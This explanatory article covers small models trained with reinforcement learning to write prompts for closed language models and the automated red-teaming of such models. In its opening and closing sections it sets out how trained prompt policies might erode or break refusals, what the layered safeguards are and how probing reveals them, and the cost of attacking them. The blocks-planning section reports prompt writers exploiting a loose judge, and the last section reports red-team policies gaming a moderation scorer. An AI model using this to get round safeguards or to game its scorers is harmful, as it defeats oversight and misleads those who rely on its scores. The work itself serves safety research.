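# Trained prompt writers and the refusals of closed language models

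## Closed models, refusals and what an outside prompt writer can reach

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights. Others, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access by the request. A model that outsiders can use only this way is called a closed model. Customers send it text through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and get text back, but they cannot inspect or change the weights.

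Customers can still choose their words, and one recent approach is to have a second, much smaller model write them. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models to write advice that made closed models better at tasks such as working out a tax bill. A small model trained to write a new prompt, or new advice, for each input is a prompt policy, and the large model that receives the text is the target model. The training needs nothing from the target except its answers, so anyone with an account can attempt it. That raises a safety question, because closed models are trained to decline harmful requests. A prompt policy might learn to get past those refusals, either because someone trains it to or as a side effect of training for something else.

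### Why a refusal is a tendency

Developers build a model in two stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to behave as a useful assistant. Safety training is part of the second stage. The developer gathers harmful, harmless and doubtful requests and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to decline the ones it should and answer the rest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's strongest model at the time, the biology examples came partly from real use and partly from synthetic conversations based on threat scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, that exists during training. Safety training mainly changes whether a model shares dangerous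 knowledge, and does not reliably remove that knowledge.

The model learns to refuse by generalising from examples, not by following a written rule, so it refuses with some probability that depends on the request and its wording. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, give a sense of the range. On a test of severe biological misuse, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of prompts. On another set about severe biological risks, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, it refused 10.3%. The two sets differ in more than wording, and OpenAI warns that the second does not resemble ordinary traffic, but a fixed rule would still not behave like this. Astra, after more safety training, scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. Half of the adversarial prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so the improvement does not come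 only from having seen the same attacks before.

Astra also wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology prompts, slightly more than Sol did. Text alone can make a model refuse more often as well as less often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions claude.ai places before each conversation improved its answers.

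### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety training was meant to prevent. For example, suppose a publisher trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the model refuses. If another reader rewords the question and the model names the murderer, the reworded question is a jailbreak.

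A prompt injection works through material that a model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a cook might ask a model to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, where the page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI model to recommend the owner's cookbook. The summary then ends by recommending the cookbook, to the detriment of the cook, who did nothing wrong. The injection succeeds because the model follows an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it, even though recommending a cookbook is a harmless act that no safety training would forbid.

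Companies use these terms slightly differently. OpenAI calls the cookbook case an "indirect" prompt injection, and calls an injection "direct" when the user tries to override the instructions of the business that runs the application. In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses "jailbreak" for any unusual prompting that gets around a model's safeguards, including the separate filters around it. OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure the model with those filters switched off, so their success rates aren't comparable to those from tests that include the filters.

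Both companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. A prompt policy can write a different prompt for every request, so it does not have to find a universal jailbreak.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Providers do not rely on safety training alone, because it can fail to stop most jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The model's own training blocked 14% of them. Adding safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them, reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

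OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers, offline detection, and action against the threats detected. Anthropic lists much the same four layers: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring, and access controls.

| Layer | When it acts | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | While the model writes its reply | A refusal in ordinary prose, or a deliberately limited answer |
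| Safety classifiers | Before or during the reply | A block, a delay, or an answer from a less capable model |
| Later review of conversations | After the reply | Usually nothing at the time |
| Account enforcement | Across many requests, often over days | A warning, stricter refusals, or loss of access |

Much of the behavior that customers attribute to the model therefore comes from layers outside it. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The outer layers also produce errors, some of which Anthropic intends. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests that slightly resemble harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin.

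### How a prompt policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is anything that turns a situation into an action. The policy acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts it towards the actions that received higher rewards.

In the tax example, the situation is a person's tax profile and the action is a note of advice. The prompt policy writes, say, eight different notes for the same profile, and the target model works out the tax once with each note. A judge then scores the results. The judge can be another model, but here a simple rule is enough, giving 1 for the correct figure and 0 for anything else. If three of the notes led to the correct figure, the algorithm changes the prompt policy's weights so that notes like those three become slightly more likely and notes like the other five slightly less likely. It then moves on to the next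 profile, and after thousands of steps the advice is noticeably better.

Training moves the prompt policy towards whatever raises the score, which may include habits that the person who chose the score never had in mind. Nobody tells the policy what good advice looks like, and the algorithm doesn't change the target's weights.

### What an outsider can change, see and afford

An outsider controls the question and any documents attached to it. API customers also control the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and choose the model and a few settings, such as the maximum length of a reply. A prompt policy can affect the model's replies only through these controls.

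A prompt sent to a closed model returns a reply or a block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, distinguishes refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text, from classifier blocks, which carry a label that software can read, and from errors that occur when the input fails a validation check. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the label usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and comes with a short explanation. Sometimes a different model writes the reply. At the launch described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries that triggered the safeguards went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who missed the switch would score the reply as if it came from the original model.

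Customers can get a summary of a Claude model's reasoning but not the full text, and asking the model to copy its reasoning into the reply can trigger a block. OpenAI gives its own red-teamers (the staff and software that attack a model to find faults before others do) access to the model's chain of thought and to the internal safeguard policies. Outsiders get neither, and the company says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so results from a developer's own attackers are a poor estimate of what a stranger with an API account would achieve.

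People disagree about how much a block should reveal. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, one of its safeguards, against its use in developing frontier AI models, worked invisibly. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company apologised for the secrecy but added that visible safeguards are easier to probe and work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false alarms for a while. Probing is a particular concern with a system that learns from feedback, because a clear label gives it more information than a silent downgrade.

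Money is the most obvious limit. Asawa and colleagues estimated that 200 training examples, run through 20 times with eight attempts each, would take 32,000 calls to a frontier model and cost thousands of dollars. They couldn't afford that, so they trained on cheaper models. The cost is similar at current prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received (a token is a word or part of one), so 32,000 calls of a thousand tokens each way would cost roughly $1,500. That may be too much for a student, but it would not stop an organised criminal group.

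Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make in a given period, slow the process further. Anthropic counts blocked requests towards these limits. It also charges for blocks in certain categories, including biology, even when the customer receives nothing. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Account enforcement probably matters more than either. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 guidance that it sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of somebody else's application. With Astra, it added a measure for accounts that it judges to be higher-risk: the model itself refuses a wider range of requests, so the target may change during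 a persistent attack. Trial and error involves many failed attempts, and when the subject is forbidden, the provider might flag any of them. An attacker who practises on another model avoids most of this, but what works there may not work on the target.

### Deliberate attack and side effect

Someone can train a prompt policy to break refusals. The judge then scores how fully the target gave the forbidden help, and the policy learns to write prompts that elicit it. Criminals might do this, and developers already use attacker models against their own products. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, looks for weaknesses in the company's models and supplies attacks to train them against. This practice is called automated red-teaming, and its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of test goals) on which an attack works.

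The other worry involves no attacker. Suppose a company trains a prompt policy to get fuller answers to chemistry students' questions. The target refuses a few of these by mistake, as Astra did with harmless biology prompts, and a refused question earns no reward. Training therefore favours advice that makes the target less likely to refuse. The company wants this for homework questions, but the same advice could also weaken refusals that were warranted. This gradual loss is called refusal erosion. Whether training creates pressure towards it depends on the tasks. Models do not normally refuse to work out a tax bill, so training a prompt policy on tax returns does not reward it for weakening refusals.

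A provider is more likely to notice the attack, because training for it would produce a stream of requests on forbidden subjects, which classifiers and account reviews are meant to catch. The chemistry company's requests would be harmless, so they would not look suspicious. Someone could discover that anything had changed only by sending the target harmful requests with and without the new advice and comparing the refusals, and a company with an honest purpose has little reason to think of doing that.

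## How a small model learns to steer a closed one

Asawa and colleagues call their prompt policy an advisor. In one of their simplest experiments, the advisor was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and the target was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small closed model. The task was to write reviews of books and films for five named users. Each user wanted reviews of a particular length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and neither model was given these preferences.

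### One round of training

A round starts with an input, such as a request to review *Frankenstein* for a user called Matei, who wants ten words. The advisor reads the request and writes a few sentences of advice. The training software pastes the advice into the target's prompt beside the original request, and the target writes a review. A simple rule counts the words and turns the count into a reward:

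reward = 1 ÷ (1 + difference from the preferred length ÷ preferred length)

A 10-word review for Matei gets a reward of 1, a 20-word review gets 0.5, and a 500-word review gets 0.02. The training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the advisor's weights, and the process repeats with the next request.

Before training, the advisor made up a preference for Matei, telling the target that he liked detailed analysis and asking for 500 to 600 words. After training, it asked for 8 to 10 words. The advisor had only the name in each request and the rewards that followed to learn from, but it went through the 450 training requests five times, which was enough to connect each name with a length.

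The researchers had made this easier by telling the advisor, in its standing instructions, to think about length. When they removed this hint, the average reward after five passes was 0.749 instead of 0.941. It reached 0.941 by the twentieth pass, so the advisor could find the right kind of advice without the hint, but more slowly.

### From rewards to an update

The raw reward is a poor guide to which advice the algorithm should encourage. A correct answer to an easy tax question is weak evidence that the advice helped, because the target might have got it right anyway. Asawa and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematical model. GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same input. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to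 estimate the expected reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Each attempt receives a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the advisor writes eight notes for one tax profile, and two of them lead the target to the correct figure. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from that mean. Two lie 0.75 away and six lie 0.25 away, so the average squared distance is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Each successful note gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points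 out that the exact values depend on a convention. Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by seven instead of eight, which would give about +1.62 and −0.54.

The algorithm then makes the two successful notes more likely and the other six less likely. Every token in a note receives the same advantage, so a phrase that made no difference gets as much credit as the phrase that helped. With enough groups this mostly averages out, because a useless phrase appears in failures as well as successes, while a phrase that raises the reward keeps becoming more likely.

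Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of the eight notes succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven succeed, each success gets about +0.38 and the single failure gets about −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. GRPO also limits the size of each update, so one lucky success changes little unless it happens again. With the usual setting, a token with a 1% probability can rise to only about 1.2% in one update, according to *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning.

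### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight rewards are the same, each equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, whether the eight attempts all succeeded or all failed. A target that refuses every time therefore gives no learning signal if the judge scores all refusals alike, because the rewards don't show which wording came closer to working.

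Rare successes make learning slow and expensive, though not impossible. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure is 1 ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1. That is about 10 attempts at a success rate of 10%, about 100 at 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. If attempts are made in fixed groups of eight, about 57% of groups contain both a success and a failure at a 10% success rate, but only 8% do at 1%, and fewer than 1% do at 0.1%. The customer pays for every call, including those in groups from which the small model learns nothing.

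Researchers therefore avoid tasks that are too hard or too easy. *DAPO* drops groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. For a programming experiment, Asawa and colleagues let the target model try each of 100 training problems five times without advice, then removed the problems it never solved, which left 56.

### Advice before, after and during the work

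In the review experiment, the advisor writes its advice before the target has done anything. Asawa and colleagues call this the two-step version and also used it for translation. It needs one call to the target for each piece of advice.

Tax returns proved harder, and for these the researchers used three steps. The target first works out the tax by itself, the advisor comments on that attempt, and the target then revises its answer. The advisor only has to check an attempt, which is easier than foreseeing every mistake, and it learned more effectively this way. Each answer takes two calls to the target instead of one, but during training the researchers could collect the first attempts once and reuse them, since the target never changes.

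A third version handles work that takes many actions, such as fixing a bug in a program. The target reads files, runs commands and edits code, and after every five actions the advisor sees what happened and writes new advice. The reward was 0 if the problem went unsolved and between 0.5 and 1 if it was solved, with more for using fewer of the 40 permitted actions. A fix in 20 actions earned 0.75, for example. On one problem, the advisor wrote a long general plan with sample code before training. After training, it told the target to look at one part of the program and gave a single search command for finding it.

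The researchers also tried letting the target request advice when it was stuck. This should have been the most efficient method, but the target rarely did so, and the researchers couldn't change that because they couldn't train it.

### What the training achieved

The table gives the results for the models used in training. It includes a rival method, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which searches for one fixed prompt to use on every input of a task. Kalamang is a language with very little written material. chrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its strings of characters match those of a reference translation.

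| Task and target model | Target alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, GPT-4.1 mini (correct answers) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang to English, GPT-4o mini (chrF) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Program faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash (share fixed) | 61.2% | 52.6% | not run | 61.2% |
| Program faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average actions) | 19.1 | 13.7 | not run | 14.4 |

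Advice from an untrained model can do harm. On tax returns, it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by almost 13 percentage points, so training had to make up that loss before it could improve on the model's unadvised score. On the programming problems, the untrained advisor made the target faster but also made it fail more often. Training recovered the lost fixes and kept most of the speed gain.

The tax result is the least certain of these. It used only 100 profiles at the easiest level of the benchmark, 75 for training and 25 for testing, so the 12-point gain over the target alone is three more correct returns. The translation test had 50 items and showed a larger effect, with a final score not far below a human expert's 51.6. The programming problems, 49 of them in the test set, all came from a single software library.

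Hidden preferences gave the clearest results. The trained advisor reached an average reward of 0.94 out of 1 for review length. In a second experiment, users wanted different reading levels, and GPT-5 mini judged that 99.6% of the reviews matched. In a third, the target wrote worked solutions to maths problems for students who differed in whether they liked being asked questions and whether they wanted to see several methods. GPT-4.1 mini gave these solutions an average score of 0.948.

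Asawa and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed every user's preferences. The trained advisor did better on all three tasks, although it had to learn the same preferences from rewards. They suggest that with the list, GPT-4o mini had to find the right entry and then follow it, whereas the advisor gave it only the relevant instruction, in wording that worked on that model. The gap grew with 100 users, where the target scored 0.62 without help, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with a trained advisor. An advisor thus learns how to get a particular target to do something, as well as what to ask for. The first skill matters more for refusals, because a target that declines a request often has the knowledge to answer it.

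Training an advisor for 20 passes did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems. The researchers think this is because the advisor could not supply any knowledge about such problems that the target model lacked. They also found that advisors trained on reviews and on maths teaching did not make the target less accurate on MATH-500, but they didn't test whether it still refused harmful requests.

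### Compared with a fixed prompt and with direct training

GEPA uses written feedback to improve prompts, whereas GRPO learns only from numerical scores. It runs a prompt on a few examples and gives the results to a language model, including the target model's reasoning and any comments from the judge. That model identifies what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same examples, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one example, so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single prompt.

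Asawa and colleagues gave GEPA as many reward calculations as their own method. GEPA still did no better than the target alone on tax returns or translation, and at best slightly better on the hidden preferences. They asked GEPA's authors to check that the comparison on preferences was fair. Matei Zaharia and Alexandros Dimakis co-wrote both papers, which makes a careless test of GEPA less likely.

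Agrawal and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in tests on six tasks, where GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. But they used GRPO to train the model that did the task, an open model with eight billion weights, rather than a separate advisor. The tasks also differed. A fixed prompt works well when a page of general rules covers most cases, as it may for a logic puzzle. It probably works less well when each input needs different knowledge, such as the meaning of a Kalamang word or the taste of one user in a hundred.

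Someone who has access to the target's weights can do better by training it directly. Asawa and colleagues compared the two methods on Kalamang, using an open target, the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Direct reinforcement learning raised its chrF score from 31.2 to 42.4. When they instead froze its weights and trained a smaller Qwen model to advise it, the score rose to 39.0. The advisor delivered about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so the final gap could be larger or smaller. This is one experiment on one task, but it suggests that outsiders can get much of the effect of training a model even when its weights are secret.

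### Earlier prompt writers

Most of the loop existed by early 2023. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) used a model with fewer than a billion weights to write hints for ChatGPT. For a news article, the hint was a list of keywords that the summary should mention. They first trained the small model on keywords from human summaries, then improved it with PPO, rewarding overlap between ChatGPT's summary and the human one. They averaged the reward over four summaries per hint because ChatGPT's output varies from one call to the next. Asawa and colleagues considered doing the same but found it too expensive. News summaries improved by only one or two points, but training on 80 conversations raised ChatGPT's combined score on a test of customer-service dialogues by up to 41.4%.

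Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a prompt rewriter by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They collected about 14,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which people or models had preferred. ChatGPT compared the answers and rewrote each prompt to bring out the better one. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate these rewrites. In GPT-4's judgments, answers to the rewritten prompts beat answers to the originals by 8.8 to 22 percentage points across five closed models. This kind of training takes little compute, but it gives the small model no feedback on how a target responds to its prompts, so the model can learn only the kinds of rewriting in its examples.

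*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) returned to reinforcement learning but produced a single instruction for each task. Earlier systems of this kind had often produced gibberish that raised the score. *PRewrite* produced readable prompts, which Kong and colleagues attribute to a more capable rewriting model and a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. As with MATH-500, the benefit depended on how much room the target had to improve. With Google's PaLM 2-S, accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 29.9% to 53.6%, while accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive rose by 0.3 points from the original prompt's 96.3%.

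*Matryoshka*, by Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), added advice over several turns. When the target failed, the small model revised its guidance and tried again. It learned first from GPT-4 examples, then from pairs of its own guidance, one that had led to success and one that had not. The average gains were 3.19 points in reasoning, 7.46 in planning and 5.82 in personalisation.

Asawa and colleagues removed two of the requirements in this earlier work. Their advisor needs no examples from an expert, and it can write any text rather than only a set form such as a list of keywords. Training one requires only a set of inputs and a way to score the results.

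### Learning from the target's past answers

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) describes a newer method that gives the prompt writer more information, including ten of the target's past attempts at a task. Each record contains the question, the target's reasoning, its answer, the judge's verdict and the correct answer. The writer, a Qwen model with nine billion weights, looks for what went wrong and writes one prompt for the whole task. The reward is the share of those ten questions that the target then answers correctly, or −0.1 if the prompt is in the wrong format. The target can then use the prompt without calling the writer for each question.

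They trained a separate writer for each of three sets of problems, with an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, as the target. On logic puzzles, the target scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, against 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. On a set of hard reasoning questions, it scored 27.5%, against 23.0% and 22.2%. On planning problems with stacks of blocks, Opus 5's prompts did better than the trained writer's, 58.1% to 46.6%, and so did GEPA's, at 50.8%. On all three sets, the small writer's gain over a plain prompt was still more than twice what it had been before training.

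Some prompt writers also exploited the judge in the blocks problems. The original scoring accepted any working plan, however long, though the instructions left this unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, neither of which was trained for the task, told the target to take every stack apart and rebuild it, which can make plans longer than necessary but always works. The trained writer never found this strategy, and many of its prompts called for short plans. Singhal and colleagues discovered the problem only after training and switched to a test that accepted only the shortest plans. Accuracy fell by 23.0 points with Sol's prompts, 20.3 with Opus 5's and 15.9 with the trained writer's.

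An outsider working on a commercial model could copy only part of this method. The writer learned from records that included the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic withhold from customers. The answers and verdicts would still be available, but they give less information about why an attempt failed.

As in the programming experiment, Singhal and colleagues removed many of the questions before training. They tested good and bad prompts on each question and kept only the questions that the target model answered correctly more often with the good prompts. This removed up to half of the questions in some problem sets. The removed questions gave the same result whatever the prompt, so the small model could not have learned anything from them.

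### What the training costs

Asawa and colleagues estimated that training with a frontier target would take 32,000 calls, assuming a task with 200 examples, 20 passes through them and eight samples per example on each pass. They trained on cheaper models instead, and the advice also helped stronger models not used in training. With the same eight samples, the tax experiment would take 24,000 rounds, because it went through its 75 examples 40 times, and the review experiment would take 18,000. The programming experiment would take only 13,440 rounds, but the target takes around 14 actions in each, so the total is probably near 190,000 calls. Asawa and colleagues used Gemini models for that experiment because they had credits for them.

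*RLPE* tested 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which required up to 128,000 answers from the target. Each training run used an open target on rented hardware and took 9 to 14 hours on five high-end graphics processors. With a commercial model, the same training would have required up to 128,000 paid calls, all visible to the provider.

Some groups do train directly against expensive closed models. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such effort at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Its seven-billion-weight model splits a problem into as many as five steps, chooses a model for each and writes its instructions. The models it could call included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available. The small model was trained on 960 problems using GRPO and a reward for correct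 final answers. Training took 200 updates of 256 samples each, or about 51,000 plans. The small model learned to have one model plan the work and others check it. The resulting system scored 87.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 84.8% for the best of its component models.

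## How red-teaming models are trained: reward, judge and variety

A developer can look for a model's faults with the same learning loop that Asawa and colleagues used for tax returns, by rewarding the prompt policy when the target fails. Scoring is harder than it was for tax returns, because a simple rule can check a tax figure but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgment. Developers usually leave that decision to another model. The search is also harder, because the developer needs to find many different faults, since each one needs fixing, whereas a tax adviser can reuse the same good advice.

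Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, both to write questions and to run the chatbot that answered them. The judge, a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained as a classifier on labelled conversations, estimated how likely each answer was to be offensive.

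Before reinforcement learning, the question-writing model's half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive answers from the chatbot, a rate of 3.7%. Training raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible" because the model was mostly exploiting one weakness. When the researchers penalised it more heavily for drifting from its original way of writing, its questions were about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as those of paid human testers. The chatbot had only a written prompt to keep it polite, so the 40% rate is weak evidence about models with modern safety training.

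### What the training maximises

Most later systems maximise some version of this quantity:

average of (judge's score − β × drift + λ × novelty)

The average is over the prompts the policy writes and the target's replies. The judge's score is high when the reply is a failure, and it may be a probability or a yes or no.

Drift measures how far training has moved the policy from the language model it started as. For a single prompt, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under the policy to its probability under the original model. A prompt that has become 100 times more likely has a drift of about 4.6. The average drift over all the policy's prompts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Penalising it, as *PRewrite* does, helps keep the prompts close to ordinary language.

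Novelty is high when a prompt differs from those the policy has already written. The weights β and λ set how much drift and novelty count relative to the judge's score. Perez and colleagues used only the score and the drift penalty.

### Why one kind of attack takes over

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of prompt. Kind A makes the target fail 30% of the time and kind B 20% of the time, each by exposing a different fault. The policy starts with 50 prompts of each kind, which produce 15 failures from A and 10 from B, so A accounts for 60% of the successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training moves the policy to the mix of the last round's successes. The next 100 prompts are then 60 of A and 40 of B, and A's share of the successes rises to 69%. After ten rounds, 98% of the prompts are of kind A. The success rate has risen only from 25% to almost 30%, and the policy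 has nearly stopped testing for the fault that B exposes.

The training has worked correctly, because writing only A gives the highest average score. If A and B succeeded equally often, every mix would have the same average score, so training could still drop B after a run of bad luck. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to maximising an average score, and argues that badly chosen rewards and poor tuning can't fully explain it.

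The drift penalty slows the collapse. In theory, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each kind of prompt by *e* raised to the power of its score divided by β. With β at 0.1, this turns the even split into 73% A and 27% B. With β at 0.01, A gets more than 99.99%. A heavy penalty therefore preserves variety but keeps the policy close to a model that was not very good at finding faults. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real policies can do worse than the theory predicts. When the score is a plain yes or no and the penalty is weak, training tends towards a single successful output, because a language model can easily learn to repeat one text.

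Chris Tava of Microsoft measured the collapse in two recent papers. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), he trained an attacker with 14 billion weights in three runs, using GRPO and a reward for success alone. He also trained the target, a small open model, as the attacker improved. The median success rate during training rose from 4.2% to 40.1%. Over the same period, attacks with the same goal became more alike, and their spread fell to between 61% and 63% of its original level. Tava measured spread by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between the lists. In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

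In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether attacks lose variety because the target's own training blocks most kinds of attack until few still work. Tava kept one target fixed, and variety fell sooner against it than against a target that was also learning. After 12 updates, attacks on the fixed target had kept 50% of their spread, compared with 89% for attacks on the learning target. After 24 updates, both figures were between 50% and 56%, and in both cases more than 80% of the attacks in the final rounds began with the same four words. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. This fits the example of A and B. Tava ran each condition only once, so the timing is uncertain, but variety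 fell in every run.

Collapse matters more to a developer than to a criminal, who may need only one method that works. The developer misses every fault that the policy has stopped testing for.

### Paying for novelty

The obvious remedy is to reward attacks less if the policy has already used them. In the example, suppose each prompt earns a bonus of 0.2 multiplied by the share of prompts of the other kind. When the policy writes 75% A and 25% B, an A prompt earns 0.30 + 0.05 on average and a B prompt earns 0.20 + 0.15. Both come to 0.35, so training no longer pushes the policy further towards A.

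Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) put this into practice in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They measured the novelty of each new prompt in two ways, by counting the short runs of words it shared with earlier prompts and by comparing its meaning with theirs. They also added a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. The policy was GPT-2, with only 137 million weights, and the judge was a classifier for hateful or toxic text.

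The novelty rewards made the prompts much more varied. When the target only had to continue a piece of text, the policy found about as many failures as ordinary reinforcement learning did. When the target followed instructions, it found more, probably because the extra exploration led it to weaknesses that a narrower search had missed. Sampling the policy's words more randomly also increased variety but fell far short of the novelty rewards, and no setting of the drift penalty gave both variety and success. Random sampling can keep producing the same small set of very different prompts, whereas a novelty reward depends on a record of what the policy has already tried.

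Hong and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies and that had produced none in Meta's own test. Their policy found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes. But the examples in the paper's main text are polite, confused replies. The classifier gave a 51% chance of being toxic to a reply that college football is not a real activity, and a 94% chance to one that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model. Some of the 196 are probably the classifier's mistakes.

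*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

### Separating goals from attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI got much of the variety from the goals they gave the policy. They first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with a question for judging success. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make the target urge its user to exercise every day, and the question would be whether the reply does that. A second language model answered the question, and its answer became the reward. The policy received one goal at a time, so it got little reward for repeating an attack that served a different goal.

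Policies trained this way still reused the same few tactics for every goal. The researchers therefore let the policy make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for making each attempt different from the earlier ones. In one version, they removed the part of the comparison that reflected the subject of the attack, so only a change of style counted. They also penalised long attacks, because the policy could otherwise make its prompts look different by adding irrelevant text.

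The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training. The table shows the results for jailbreaks. Variety is the average distance between attacks, so zero would mean that they were identical.

| Training method | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacker sees one example) | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
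| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding success alone gave the highest success rate and almost no variety. Separate goals and repeated attempts recovered more than half of the untrained attacker's variety while keeping most of the success. The novelty method's results varied so much across its three runs that its 69% is a very rough estimate.

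The success rates have a serious weakness because OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that detects unsafe text, both judged whether each attack had succeeded and supplied part or all of the reward. When Beutel and colleagues instead judged attacks by whether the reply met the assigned goal, the success-only policy scored 0% and the policies that made several attempts scored 3%. Even the best method, with one attempt per goal, reached only 15%. The policies had mostly learned to raise the moderation score and ignore the goal.

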